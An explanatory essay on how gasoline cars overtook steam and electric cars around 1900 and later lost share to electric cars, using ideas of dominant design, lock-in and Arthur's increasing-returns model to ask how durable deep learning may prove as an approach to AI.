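# How gasoline cars held the market for a century and electric cars returned, and what this suggests about the durability of deep learning

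## Three kinds of car, dominant designs and deep learning

Three kinds of car came onto the market in the 1890s. Steam cars had a boiler, electric cars had a battery, and gasoline cars had an internal combustion engine, which burns fuel inside its cylinders. Gasoline cars began in third place in the United States, where the 1900 census counted 936 of them among 4,192 cars built. Foreman-Peck reports in *'Technological Lock-in' and the Power Source for the Motor Car* that by 1904 American manufacturers were making 21,692 cars a year, all but 300 of them with internal combustion engines.

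Gasoline cars then held nearly the whole market for about a century, until batteries improved. In 2025 electric cars made up a quarter of new car sales worldwide, according to the International Energy Agency's annual survey, *Global EV Outlook 2026*. Modern sales figures count two kinds of car as electric: battery electric cars, which have only a motor and a rechargeable battery, and plug-in hybrids, which also have an engine but can still charge from the grid.

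Economists have argued over this history for decades because it bears on how one technology drives out its rivals and how long it can keep them out. People now ask the same questions about deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems.

### How the three cars worked

A steam car burned its fuel outside the engine. A burner heated water in a boiler, the steam expanded into cylinders and pushed pistons, and the pistons turned the axle. Steam pushes hard even when the wheels are barely moving, so the car needed no gearbox, which made it simple and cheap to build. The light American steamers of 1900 ran on gasoline or paraffin, so they burned much the same fuel as gasoline cars. Using the heat to make steam wasted a good deal of it. Foreman-Peck reports that in an American trial of 1902, steamers averaged 8.4 miles per gallon of fuel and gasoline cars 16.1.

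Steam cars could also take up to 45 minutes to start on a cold morning, although the flash boiler, which heats a small quantity of water at a time, shortened the wait. Most of them let their used steam escape, and in the 1902 trial these cars used roughly 80 to 115 gallons of water per 100 miles. A condenser, which turns used steam back into water, largely solved this problem. In the same trial, cars from White, a maker that adopted condensers, used less than 10 gallons per 100 miles. But condensers made steam cars more expensive, and their main attraction was their low price.

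A gasoline engine has no boiler. It draws air and fuel vapour into a cylinder, compresses the mixture and ignites it with a spark. The hot gas drives the piston down, which turns a crankshaft. Because the fuel burns inside the cylinder, less heat is lost than in a steam engine. But the engine cannot start itself, because something has to turn it through its first intake and compression. In 1900 the driver did this with a hand crank, and if the engine fired at the wrong moment, the crank could kick back and break the driver's arm. The engine also gives useful force only within a range of speeds, and none at rest, so the car needed a clutch and a gearbox, and the driver had to learn to change gear. The car was also noisy, and it shook and smelled.

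The electric car turned stored energy into motion in the fewest steps. Its lead-acid battery held plates of lead and lead dioxide in sulphuric acid. The plates reacted with the acid to drive a current through a motor, and charging reversed the reaction. An electric motor can pull from a standstill, so drivers didn't have to crank it or change gears. The cars also had no boiler to heat, and they were clean and quiet.

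The battery caused nearly all of the electric car's problems. Foreman-Peck describes electric cars of the late 1890s that needed a slow recharge every 16 miles. Their batteries were extremely heavy, were damaged by road vibration, and needed replacing at least every other year. Specially prepared vehicles covered 180 to 190 miles on one charge, but their setups could not have been sold commercially. A New York depot in 1898 had hydraulic lifts to raise electric cabs and claw arms to pull out their batteries. Electric cars were of little use away from cities with charging stations.

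Engineers could hope to fix all of these weaknesses. The condenser was already available, and the electric starter, which replaced the crank, arrived in 1912. A battery good enough for electric cars to compete in the main car market took most of a century to develop.

### Terms for how one technology wins and stays

A *dominant design* is the product form that most producers and buyers settle on after a period of competing forms. William Abernathy and James Utterback, two American management scholars, developed the idea in the 1970s from the car industry. Utterback's *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries* describes an early period when nobody knows quite what users want and firms try many different products in flexible workshops. Then one design satisfies a broad class of users, competition shifts towards price, and firms put their effort into the production process.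 Changing the product becomes expensive because it now means changing the factory. Ford, for example, built five different engines between 1905 and 1909, then settled on the Model T. Within 15 years it was making two million engines of that one design a year, with only incremental changes.

Scholars do not agree on how to recognise a dominant design. Murmann and Frenken (2006), in *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs*, reviewed the empirical studies and found several tests. Abernathy required a design to spread through almost the entire industry. Philip Anderson and Michael Tushman required it to hold more than half of new sales for at least four years, and thought one could identify the winner only in retrospect.

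How long a design lasts also depends on the level at which it is defined. Abernathy dated the victory of internal combustion over steam and electricity to 1902, but he also named the V-8, an engine with eight cylinders in two banks, as the dominant design of the 1930s. Both can be right, since the earlier date concerns the principle of the engine and the later one a particular layout of it. In AI, deep learning seems comparable to internal combustion. The transformer, the neural network architecture introduced in 2017 on which most large language models are built, is closer to the V-8, and researchers could replace it without leaving deep learning.

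A *technological paradigm* is a shared way of solving a class of technical problems, which also steers what engineers try next. Dosi (1982) introduced the term in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, modelling it on Thomas Kuhn's scientific paradigms. A paradigm includes a view of which problems matter, what knowledge will solve them, and what counts as progress. Engineers who worked within the gasoline paradigm asked how to get more power from a lighter engine, and a better battery would not have solved their problem.

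A technology has *increasing returns* if it becomes more attractive as more people use it. Arthur (1983) gives one reason in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. As more people adopt a technology, its makers gain experience, and the next version becomes better. His examples of competing technologies include the steam, electric and gasoline cars of the 1890s. Each additional gasoline driver also made it more worthwhile to open a filling station, and more filling stations made the next gasoline car more useful. Wider use can also make a technology less attractive. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as it spreads, because builders use up the good dam sites.

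Increasing returns can produce *path dependence*, where an outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on the merits of the options. Arthur imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead, everyone joins it, and a dog running into the road at the right moment might have settled which side it was. A real example is the standard railway gauge, which Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, traces to the horse-drawn coal carts of one English mining district. Most engineers since have preferred a wider gauge. Foreman-Peck considers and rejects a path-dependent explanation for the car, in which steam lost because drivers ran short of roadside horse troughs to refill from at a critical moment.

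*Lock-in* occurs when switching to a rival technology is unattractive for each user or producer because of what has been built around the leading one. Puffert recounts that the economist Paul David gave three conditions for it: parts that have to fit one another, increasing returns to a common technique, and investments that are hard to reverse. A motorist in 1930 who wanted an electric car faced all three, since the garages, mechanics and fuel pumps along the roads served gasoline cars. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) presents a model in which an economy can become locked into a technology that is not the best available, and ordinary taxes or subsidies may fail to shift it.

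Economists disagree about whether markets get stuck with inferior technologies. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that if people can see a better option, somebody can profit by steering buyers towards it, for instance by selling below cost at first and raising the price later. On their view, an apparently inferior technology survives only where switching would cost more than it gained, so keeping it is efficient. Puffert answers that the interesting cases are those where nobody could foresee the payoffs. That seems a fair description of 1900, when no buyer or maker could have known what a battery would cost a century later.

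A *complement* is a separate product or network that a technology needs to be useful. Gasoline cars needed fuel pumps and decent roads between towns. Electric cars needed a power grid and, above all, batteries, which carmakers could buy from other companies and which could improve for reasons unrelated to cars.

Writers who use these terms draw opposite lessons from the car. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2022) cites the combustion engine's victory over cleaner alternatives to warn that an inferior design can become dominant and hard to leave. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, most economists today would say that the market picked the best car of its time. Foreman-Peck agrees with them, at least about the early years, arguing that the contest was over before mass production could have locked anything in. The two sides are partly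 talking about different decades, since gasoline could have won on merit around 1902 and still have been protected by lock-in by 1930.

### The story in dates

| Period | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1890s to about 1904 | Open contest between steam, electric and gasoline cars, which gasoline wins |
| About 1904 to the 2010s | Gasoline dominance; electric cars keep a small market in American cities until the First World War |
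| 1960 to 2003 | Carmakers and governments try to revive electric cars, and some try steam again; none of the attempts lasts |
| 1991 onwards | Lithium-ion batteries go on sale, first for portable electronics, and reach production cars around 2008 |
| 2017 | World sales of conventional cars, meaning those with an engine and no hybrid system, peak (IEA) |
| 2025 | Electric cars reach 25% of new car sales, up from 4% in 2020 (IEA) |

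The 2017 row refers to the number of cars sold, while the percentages for 2020 and 2025 are sales shares, or fractions of all new cars sold that year. Fleet share, the fraction of all cars in use, trails sales share by many years because people keep their cars for a long time. Losing a quarter of sales ended the engine's monopoly, but the engine was still dominant in 2025 by Anderson and Tushman's test of half the market.

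### Deep learning, and why its durability matters

Deep learning is a way of getting a computer to do something without writing out the rules. Engineers set up a network of many layers of simple units, joined by adjustable numbers called weights. They feed it examples and measure how far its output is from the right answer. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and the training program shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. After very many such steps, the weights hold patterns that nobody programmed.

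AI had other leading approaches before deep learning. Klinger and colleagues recall the symbolic methods of the 1950s, which carried out logical operations, and the expert systems of the 1980s, which stored human specialists' knowledge and rules of thumb. Many of the key ideas in deep learning also date from the 1950s and 1980s. They became practical only in the 2010s, when there was enough data, suitable software and the right hardware, particularly graphics chips developed for video games. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, calls it a "hardware lottery" when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software. Graphics chips were a complement to deep learning that came from outside AI, just as the battery came from outside the car industry.

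How long deep learning lasts matters to people who work on AI safety or try to forecast AI progress, because much of what they know is about deep learning systems. Research and forecasts that rely on how today's systems work will apply to later systems only to the extent that engineers build those in a similar way. In cars, decades of work on cleaning up exhaust gases are of no use in a battery electric model, while seat belts carry over unchanged. In AI, methods for reading what a trained network's weights represent would be of little use on a system without such weights. Forecasts that extrapolate from the computing power used in training would lose their basis if a successor got its abilities some other way. Tests of what a system does should transfer better, because they don't depend on what is inside it.

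The remaining questions about the history of the car are how long a leading approach lasts and what ends its lead. Abernathy's date of 1902 for the engine principle and the sales peak of 2017 are 115 years apart, but a particular engine such as the Model T's had a far shorter run, so a duration means little unless we specify whether it refers to the principle or to a particular engine. A lead might end because the leader runs out of room to improve, governments turn against it, a rival improves by itself, or a complement that the rival had always lacked arrives. The signs to watch for differ in each case. For example, someone in 1985 who wanted early warning of the electric car's return would have learned more from laboratories working on batteries for portable electronics than from car showrooms.

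## Why gasoline cars beat steam and electric cars, 1895 to 1920

### The count of 1899

The belief that steam and electric cars once led the American market rests on a single count. The 1900 census recorded 1,681 steam cars, 1,575 electric cars and 936 gasoline cars built in 1899. Kirsch and Mom (2002), in *Visions of Transportation*, object that these totals mix cars for private buyers with cabs for hire. They estimate that the Electric Vehicle Company accounted for about 850 of the electric vehicles. Excluding its cabs leaves about 725 electric cars for private use, fewer than the number of gasoline cars.

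The correction is uncertain because the figure of 850 cabs is an estimate of the company's whole fleet in about 1901, and the company need not have built them all in 1899. The estimate is the sum of 650 cabs in New York, Boston and Washington, 109 in Chicago and perhaps 90 elsewhere. Kirsch and Mom also calculate, from the number of lead plates the company's battery supplier delivered, that it could have owned 269 cabs by the middle of 1898. If it did, only about 580 of the 850 could date from 1899 or later, and subtracting 580 leaves electric cars slightly ahead of gasoline cars, by 995 to 936. Among private buyers in 1899, electric and gasoline cars were probably about level, with steam cars well ahead of both.

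The United States was also unusual. Foreman-Peck reports that French makers built around 5,800 cars in 1900, more than American makers did, and that most of the French cars ran on gasoline. In Britain, a writer estimated in 1902 that at least nine in ten cars on the road had internal combustion engines. The table gives Foreman-Peck's count of the makers that started making cars between 1895 and 1904, by type of car.

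| Country | Gasoline | Steam | Electric |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 426 | 133 | 71 |
| Britain | 294 | 20 | 20 |
| France | 292 | 9 | 21 |
| Germany | 80 | 2 | 12 |

So gasoline cars did not have to catch up in Europe. American makers, however, took up steam and electric cars in large numbers and then quickly dropped them, which needs explaining. *Car Wars* (Rhodes, 2014) reports that the trade journal *Motor World* printed the census figures in September 1902 with a warning that they were already out of date, because gasoline was by then clearly ahead.

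### Speed, price and batteries

Most historians since the 1950s have held that the electric car lost because it was inferior. Kirsch and Mom trace this view to John Rae, who in 1955 blamed the cab company's failure on avoidable errors of judgment. James Flink later called the gasoline engine inherently superior, and Richard Schallenberg, a historian of batteries, thought the company had chosen the wrong technology.

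Speed figures from around 1900 mostly favour gasoline cars. Foreman-Peck used the results of French road races to measure how fast gasoline cars improved. The average speed of the finishers, nearly all of them gasoline cars, rose from 11.8 miles per hour in June 1895 to 30.8 in March 1900. An electric car held the world speed record in the late 1890s, but it was a specially built, streamlined car that covered a single kilometre. By 1900 electric and steam cars could come close to the best gasoline cars in one-mile trials but no longer match them.

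Electric cars were also expensive. In the census, the average electric car was valued at $1,822 and the average gasoline car at $938. According to British figures from 1900, an electric two-seater cost about 1.8 times as much to run as a gasoline one, even before counting the electric car's depreciation. Electric cars had a range of 40 to 60 miles on good, flat roads, according to Rhodes, and the battery then took many hours to recharge.

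The battery's short lifespan may have been a worse fault than its limited range. Kirsch and Mom also studied a Paris electric cab firm, the Compagnie française de voitures électromobiles. They concluded that doubling the battery's energy density, the energy it stores for its weight or size, would not have been enough to make the firm profitable, because the batteries wore out too quickly. They judged that the batteries of the day would have been just as unacceptable for starting, lighting and ignition in a gasoline car.

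American evidence supports this. Fred Jenkins of the Chicago Edison company reported in 1899 that electric cabs averaged only seven miles per charge, because the depot changed the battery every time a cab came in. Range was therefore not a problem for these cabs, but their owners still had to pay to replace the battery plates as they fell apart. Kirsch and Mom think that battery life limited any hope of long-term profit until a better lead-acid battery, the Exide, arrived in 1902. Tyres were another expense, and an executive recalled that the early ones had lasted two or three hundred miles.

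The difference between range and durability matters because makers solved the durability problem sooner. Kirsch and Mom distinguish an early generation of electric vehicles, which were horse carriages with motors, from a second generation between 1905 and 1910, which had pneumatic tyres and more reliable, longer-lasting batteries. Historians who call the electric car inferior are mainly describing the early generation, the only one available when American makers and buyers chose between gasoline, steam and electric cars.

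Thomas Edison tried to eliminate the battery problem altogether with a nickel-iron battery, which used nickel and iron compounds in an alkaline solution instead of lead in acid. In 1901 he announced that a breakthrough was close. The first version went on sale in 1903 and failed, and the finished battery followed in 1909. Rhodes describes it as better than lead-acid batteries but more expensive, and far short of what Edison had promised.

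David Kirsch, who co-wrote *Visions of Transportation*, told Rhodes that the promise of a better battery hurt electric cars. Anyone who believed in 1901 that a much better battery was about to appear had a good reason to put off buying an electric car. In Kirsch's view, many of these people bought a gasoline car or no car at all. The dates are consistent with this, since gasoline took its lead between 1900 and 1905 and the number of American firms entering electric car production peaked in 1901. But they are equally consistent with buyers disliking the existing batteries, and Kirsch offers no sales figures that would distinguish between these explanations. The effect was probably real but small, because European buyers turned to gasoline earlier than Americans did, without waiting for Edison's battery.

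Electric trucks also make it hard to conclude that electric vehicles were simply inferior. Delivery firms could use the same batteries that were inadequate for private motorists, because a delivery truck drove a short, known route and returned every night to a depot with a mechanic. Kirsch and Mom note that many American cities had fleets of electric trucks into the 1920s. *The Electric Truck in America* (1998) reports that engineers nevertheless tend to blame the battery's weight and low energy density, but argues that explanations based mainly on non-technical causes are more convincing.

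Rudi Volti argues more generally in *Why Internal Combustion?* (Invention & Technology) that a technology is superior only relative to a need, and that its superiority often depends on complementary technologies. His example is the gasoline engine, which was of little use in a car without a gearbox. Émile Levassor introduced a crude sliding-gear transmission, which he called brutal but effective, in 1891, before the American car market opened.

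### The Electric Vehicle Company

Electric cars may also have lost because the largest firm behind them, the Electric Vehicle Company, chose to rent out cabs with drivers rather than sell cars to the public. The company, founded in 1897, owned, charged and repaired the cabs itself. Rides cost a dollar for the first two miles and 50 cents for each mile after that. Kirsch and Mom see this as a sensible extension of the electric streetcar. The company's backers, who included the streetcar financier William C. Whitney, wanted to offer a single electric transport service for a whole city, on both rails and roads.

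This arrangement suited the batteries of 1899 well. Lead-acid batteries needed skilled care, heavy lifting gear and frequent replacement, and a central depot could spread those costs over hundreds of cabs, while a private owner would have had to bear them alone. Passengers never had to think about charging, because cabs swapped their low batteries for charged ones at the depot.

The early results were modest. In one June, a small fleet of cabs in New York took 632 telephone calls and carried 1,580 passengers over 4,400 miles. Kirsch and Mom calculate that each cab made one to three trips a day and that the fleet took in between $1,080 and $1,580. They don't consider this profitable, but they think it suggested that a fleet of a hundred cabs would be.

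Whitney's group wanted far more than a hundred cabs. In 1899 it merged the company with the motor carriage business of Albert Pope, a bicycle manufacturer who had become the country's largest maker of motor vehicles. The combined firm announced plans for as many as 12,000 cabs. It also bought George Selden's patent on the gasoline car, which would have given it some control over the rival technology. Rae thought it put about 2,000 cabs into service, and Kirsch and Mom estimated 850 for about 1901, both a small fraction of the plan. The firm, which the press nicknamed the "Lead Cab Trust", defaulted in 1907.

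Its New York cab service outlived it. The drivers went on strike in 1906, and in 1907 a fire destroyed hundreds of electric cabs. That year a competitor imported gasoline cabs from Europe, fitted with taximeters. Richard Meade, who ran the electric service, began switching to gasoline cabs and stopped running electric ones in 1912. He found that the gasoline cabs had fewer accidents because they were lighter and easier to control, while the electric cabs skidded badly on their solid tyres.

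Meade kept the rental business and changed the cars, which counts against the view that the business was the main problem. But he was comparing new gasoline cabs with electric cabs of an old design, at a time when electric cabs in Europe already ran on pneumatic tyres. Renting was difficult for gasoline cab firms too. Kirsch and Mom cite an American trade journal's claim that average receipts per cab fell by half as the novelty wore off. In Paris and Berlin, many new gasoline cab firms failed because their vehicles broke down so often.

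Kirsch and Mom conclude that gasoline beat electricity at the same time as the privately owned car beat the car as a service. Private ownership helped gasoline win because it took away the depot, which had made the battery manageable. The company's collapse also damaged the reputation of electric cars in general, and Kirsch told Rhodes that this affected the industry for years. But the failure of one American company can't be why French and British buyers preferred gasoline, and many of them already did before the company failed.

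### Touring, the Model T and the electric starter

Most private buyers in 1900 were rich men, and according to Rhodes they cared far more about touring the countryside than about short trips in town. Gasoline suited touring because merchants already sold it across the country as a cheap by-product of making kerosene for lamps, while small towns and farms had almost no electricity. Drivers could also refill a tank in minutes, whereas an electric car took hours to charge even where there was a charging point.

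Bad American roads protected electric cars for a while, since few cars of any kind could get far from the city. Foreman-Peck notes that electric cars sold well in New York from 1905 until about 1914. He cites the historian James Laux, who attributed this to the state of the roads around the city and to New York's unusually large number of women drivers. Many women preferred electric cars, which were clean, quiet and easy to start. Henry Ford's wife drove one. But men generally decided what to buy, and a family that could afford only one car needed one that could do everything.

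Ford built that car, the Model T, which went on sale in 1908 for about $850. The average American car that year cost about $3,000, more than nine times the country's income per head, according to Eli, Hausman and Rhode (2023) in *The Model T*. Ford kept the car's weight to about 1,200 pounds by using vanadium steel, so a small engine could drive it, and he gave it enough ground clearance for unpaved roads. In 1913 he introduced the moving assembly line, and the labour needed to assemble a chassis fell from 12.5 hours that summer to 2 hours and 38 minutes by December.

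The price of a Model T fell by roughly half between 1909 and 1915. Annual production rose from 10,660 in the first year to 170,211 in 1913 and more than 900,000 in 1920. Around 1913 Ford made 96% of cars sold for less than $600, and by 1917 more than 40% of the cars on American roads were Fords.

Eli and colleagues sorted the states into four groups by the share of people living in the countryside. From 1908 to 1915, the number of cars per head grew by 840% in the least rural group and by 2,050% in the most rural. At the start of 1923, rural counties had more Model Ts per head than other counties, but no more cars of other makes. The Model T therefore seems to have attracted new motorists, many of them farmers, as well as buyers from other makers. Most of these new motorists could not have charged an electric car at home.

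Gasoline cars had already beaten steam and electric cars by the time the Model T appeared. In 1904 a single gasoline model, the low-priced Oldsmobile, outsold all steam and electric cars together. The Model T then brought gasoline cars to a market many times larger, where makers of steam and electric cars had almost nothing to offer.

The dates also count against the electric starter as an explanation. Cadillac began selling cars with Charles Kettering's starter in 1912, and Matt Anderson, a curator at the Henry Ford Museum, calls it the last nail in the coffin of electric and steam cars. Drivers no longer had to crank a gasoline car by hand, which removed one of the best reasons to buy an electric one. But millions of buyers still cranked their cars in the years that followed. Eli and colleagues note that Ford offered no starter on the Model T before 1919 and made it standard only in 1926.

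The Model T and the electric car had different buyers. Farmers who bought a Model T had never been likely to buy an electric car. Electric car buyers were wealthy city drivers, and by 1913 they could choose among many gasoline cars with starters. The starter probably had little effect on the mass market but a large one on the electric car's last niche, which was gone by the end of the First World War.

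The starter is a small electric drive inside a gasoline car, in which a battery powers a motor that turns the engine until it fires. Mom (1997) uses the term "Pluto effect" for the wider process in which the gasoline car took over its rival's features, and he describes the modern car as an electrified one. Batteries that could survive years of shaking helped electric cars, but they also contributed to this process by making a dependable starter possible. Electric car makers borrowed too, and from about 1910 their cars came to resemble gasoline ones. Gasoline cars gained more from the exchange, because a small battery was enough to give them the electric car's convenience, while nothing electric car makers could copy from them would make refuelling quick.

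### The missing electricity supply

Taalbi and Nielsen (2021), in *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, blame the electricity supply for the electric car's defeat. They assembled data on more than 36,000 passenger car models that American makers offered between 1895 and 1942. They combined each model's specifications with information about where its maker was based, including the roads, gasoline availability and electricity supply, and used this data to build a statistical model of how producers chose between kinds of car.

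Taalbi and Nielsen first examined the claim that electric cars were inferior, and found less support for it than most historians had. Electric cars cost more on average, but mostly because makers aimed them at wealthy customers, according to Anthropocene's *Q* (2021), a magazine report on the study. Once Taalbi and Nielsen adjusted for performance and other features, electric and gasoline cars cost about the same. The two kinds also had similar ranges, which grew at similar rates from the mid-1890s to the mid-1910s. Their Scientific American article, *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*, gives the average range of an electric car in the 1910s as about 90 miles.

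The two groups of makers did differ in location. Makers of electric cars tended to be in counties that had received electricity early and were adding generating capacity fast. Electric models also did best in cities with many paved roads, because their heavy batteries made them hard to drive on poor ones. Power companies were slow to reach households, which they found unprofitable to serve. Federal loans for rural electrification came only with the New Deal in the 1930s. Taalbi and Nielsen argue that by then the industry had been committed to gasoline for about two decades.

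Taalbi and Nielsen then simulated what car makers would have chosen in 1902 if the country had already reached its 1917 or 1922 level of electrification, 15 or 20 years early. In both cases, more makers chose electric cars, enough to tip the balance in favour of electric, especially in the big cities. *Infrastructure killed the electric car* (Bakker, 2021), a commentary in the same issue of the journal, puts the electric share in the 20-year case at 68 to 79%. Taalbi and Nielsen think the most likely outcome would have been a divided market, with electric cars in the cities and gasoline cars for touring and the countryside.

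Those percentages are based on the Taalbi and Nielsen dataset, which describes car models, not sales. A Model T that sold by the hundred thousand may count for no more than an electric carriage that sold by the dozen. The percentages are therefore good evidence of what makers found worth offering, but much weaker evidence of what Americans would have driven.

It is also hard to tell whether electricity attracted electric car makers, because counties with early power stations were richer and more urban, and the study's measures of roads and local markets can only partly correct for that. Demand could also have come first, since power companies had more reason to expand where customers wanted to charge vehicles. Foreman-Peck instead says that makers set up in flat cities such as Cleveland and Chicago because electric cars climbed hills badly. Those cities may well have had good electricity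 supplies too.

The simulation changes the grid but holds much else fixed. A driver in 1902 with the electricity supply of 1922 would still have had a 1902 battery, and the 90-mile average dates from the following decade. Even with a similar range, an electric car that took all night to recharge was worse for touring than a gasoline car that took minutes to refill. A fair price for the quality also didn't help buyers who wanted a cheap car, because nobody made a cheap electric one. If there had been more electric cars, gasoline car makers would presumably have responded too, perhaps by fitting starters sooner.

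Comparing Germany with Britain gives a rough check on the size of the effect. Foreman-Peck reports that London used a fifth as much electric power per head as Berlin in 1905, and he thinks cheaper and better electricity helps explain Germany's interest in electric cars. By his count, electric car makers were 13% of German entrants and 6% of British ones. The difference is in the direction Taalbi and Nielsen would predict, but even in Germany, gasoline makers outnumbered electric ones by more than six to one.

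Britain later had a similar experience. The National Grid brought electricity prices down in the 1930s, and British firms then took up electric delivery vehicles, such as the milk float, more eagerly than firms anywhere else, but private motorists stayed with gasoline. Electricity supply probably held electric cars back, and an earlier grid could well have given them a large and lasting share of city traffic. There is much weaker evidence that it would have made most cars nationwide electric.

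### Why steam lost

Steam cars had no battery and did not depend on the grid. In 1899 they were the most common cars in America and the cheapest, with an average value of $682. Yet they declined even faster than electric cars. Eight American firms began making steam cars in 1898 and 34 in 1901, but only six in 1904.

Foreman-Peck explains both the boom and the collapse of steam cars by the cost of fuel. A steam car was cheaper to build than a gasoline car but burned about twice as much fuel per mile. That tradeoff was reasonable in the United States, where gasoline cost 11 to 14 cents a gallon, but not in Europe, where it cost perhaps double. As cars became more reliable, people drove them further and kept them longer, so fuel came to matter more than the purchase price, and steam cars became a bad buy in America too.

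We can check this with his figures. In the American trial of 1902, steamers averaged 8.4 miles per gallon and gasoline cars 16.1. At 3,000 miles a year and 12 cents a gallon, a steamer's owner would pay about $20 more a year for fuel. The average steamer cost $256 less than the average gasoline car, so the extra fuel would take over twelve years to cancel that saving, or about six years at European fuel prices. Fuel prices therefore account well for the difference between the continents, but the extra fuel cost looks too small to have driven Americans out of steam cars within three or four years.

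The cost of fixing steam's faults seems a better explanation. Makers who fixed the slow starting and heavy water use could no longer keep prices low. In a 650-mile British reliability trial in 1902, four steamers from Locomobile, the best-known cheap American make, averaged about 15 miles per gallon. Two of them cost £200 and two cost £300. Two improved steamers from White averaged about 24 miles per gallon and scored as well as the gasoline cars in their price range. But a White cost £300, while the gasoline cars cost about £260 on average and got 35.5 miles per gallon. Someone who could afford a good steamer could buy an equally good gasoline car that used less fuel.

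Makers such as Olds were meanwhile learning to build gasoline cars cheaply for the bottom of the market. Most of the easy improvements to the steam engine, an old technology, had already been made, while improvements to the gasoline engine had nearly tripled the speed of the French racers in five years.

Steam probably would not have won even if Ford had adopted it. The historian Charles McLaughlin argued in 1965 that it would have, because the Stanley brothers made excellent steam cars but refused to mass-produce them. Foreman-Peck replies that Locomobile built its steamer in larger numbers than any gasoline car of its day, and this early lead did not save it. The steam boom had also ended four years before the first Model T. A Ford steamer might have kept steam alive as a minority choice, but Ford would have had to start from a technology that most makers had already abandoned.

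The 1914 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease came about ten years too late to have decided the matter, though another popular story says it did. American authorities closed public horse troughs to stop the infection from spreading, which deprived steam-car drivers of places to stop for water. But gasoline cars already made up at least three quarters of American output in 1904. Foreman-Peck's figure of 300 for all the steam and electric cars built that year would make the share higher, but it may be too low, since Rhodes says only that the two together came to fewer than Oldsmobile's 5,000 or so.

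White's condenser cars had also needed little water since 1902, so a driver who depended on horse troughs in 1914 was driving an old-fashioned steamer. The trough closures may have annoyed the remaining owners and put off a few buyers. Stanley, the last major maker, still built 730 steam cars in 1917.

### Chance, merit and timing

Foreman-Peck argues against chance as the explanation for steam's defeat. If steam had an even chance of winning in each of four countries, and the four contests were independent, there would be only a 1 in 16 chance of it losing all four. Its defeat in all four therefore suggests that the odds were against it from the start.

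The contests were not really independent, as some of his own evidence shows. American engineers read European journals, half of the gasoline cars in the American trial of 1902 came from Europe, and in 1905 Ford took a part from a wrecked French car to find out what steel it was made of. If Europe and America count as two separate contests, steam would lose both by chance one time in four, so the result would not be surprising. The argument still has some force, because France and Britain ended up with the same kind of car under very different conditions. France had good roads, while Britain had restrictive laws and expensive electricity.

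Chance had more influence on how badly the losers did than on which car won. Edison happened to promise his battery just as buyers were deciding which type of car to buy, and the largest electric vehicle firm happened to be taken over by financiers who announced 12,000 cabs before they had a battery that lasted. With better luck in both cases, American electric cars might have kept a larger niche for longer, but they probably still could not have crossed open country in 1902.

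By about 1902, the gasoline car was the best choice on merit for a private owner who wanted to leave the city, the customer most makers were pursuing. But delivery firms had good reasons to keep their electric trucks, as did many city drivers with electric cars until gasoline cars got electric starters.

Timing did the most to turn this advantage into a near-monopoly. The gearbox that made the gasoline engine usable dated from 1891, and a national trade in its fuel existed by 1900. The electric car got what it needed later and one piece at a time: more durable batteries between 1905 and 1910, Edison's battery in 1909, and a grid that might have supported it in the cities around 1917 or 1922. By then gasoline cars had the low prices, the new rural motorists and most of the industry's engineers. An electric car of 1915 was far better than one of 1900, but its gasoline competitors now included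 a Ford at roughly half its 1909 price and a Cadillac with a starter.

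## How the gasoline car's lead reinforced itself

By 1904 nearly every new American car ran on gasoline. Over the following decades oil companies, road builders, mechanics and property developers adapted to the cars people were buying, and each gasoline car sold made the next one a little more attractive. How well this protected gasoline from competitors depends on how much each new user added to its appeal and whether those gains ever stopped. Brian Arthur's model of competing technologies expresses both factors mathematically.

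### A model of a self-reinforcing lead

Arthur worked out the model in 1983 and published its best-known version in 1989. The 1989 article has more than 13,000 citations, according to Page in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*.

In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, choose A or B, and keep what they chose. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B. A buyer's payoff from a technology is a fixed amount that depends on the buyer's taste, plus a bonus for every earlier buyer who chose it. The bonus represents the improvements that come with wider use, such as better designs or more places to buy fuel.

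Take a buyer who prefers B. When neither technology has any users, B gives this buyer a higher payoff than A, and the difference is the taste gap. If A then gets ahead, it earns a larger bonus than B. The extra bonus equals A's lead in users multiplied by the return per adopter. The buyer switches to A once the extra bonus exceeds the taste gap, which happens when

lead > (taste gap) / (return per adopter).

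With a taste gap of 2 and a return of 0.1 per adopter, the critical lead is 2 / 0.1 = 20. At a lead of 20, a buyer who prefers B is indifferent, and at 21 that buyer chooses A. Buyers who prefer A already choose it, so from then on everyone chooses A and its lead grows with every sale.

Until that happens, the lead moves up or down by one depending on who arrives next. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online guide to the mathematics, treats the lead as a random walk between two barriers, one for each technology. The walk eventually reaches one barrier and stops. If the taste gap is 2 on both sides, this takes roughly 400 buyers on average, and A and B are equally likely to win. If A starts with five users and B with none, A's chance of winning rises to about 62%.

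The contest can also favor one technology. If people who prefer A have a taste gap of 6 instead of 2, B needs a lead of 60 to win them over, while A still needs only 20 to win over B's supporters, and A wins about three times in four. Something like this was true around 1900, when motorists who wanted to tour the countryside had almost no use for an electric car, but many city drivers could have managed with a gasoline one.

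Once a technology is far ahead, its rival has to improve a great deal to win users. If A leads by 1,000 users, that lead gives it an extra bonus of 100. B's own supporters prefer B by 2, so B must improve by 98 before even they are willing to choose it. To attract the people who prefer A by 2, B must improve by more than 102.

Subsidies are hard to judge for the same reason. A subsidy worth 90 to each buyer of B would change nobody's choice, and one worth 103 would move the whole market to B at once. People would buy both technologies for a while only if the subsidy were between 98 and 102. Arthur therefore advised governments with a clear favourite to support it at the outset, when a little support can still decide the result.

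Lock-in can also happen without an accident. In the most common real case, according to Arthur, people adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, and then the conditions change. Suppose the first 1,000 buyers all want a touring car and choose A, and every later buyer wants a city car and prefers B by 2. The later buyers still choose A, because its bonus of 100 outweighs that preference. This version fits American cars better than the random one. Gasoline won on merit around 1902, and it already had the users when longer-lasting batteries and a better urban grid arrived.

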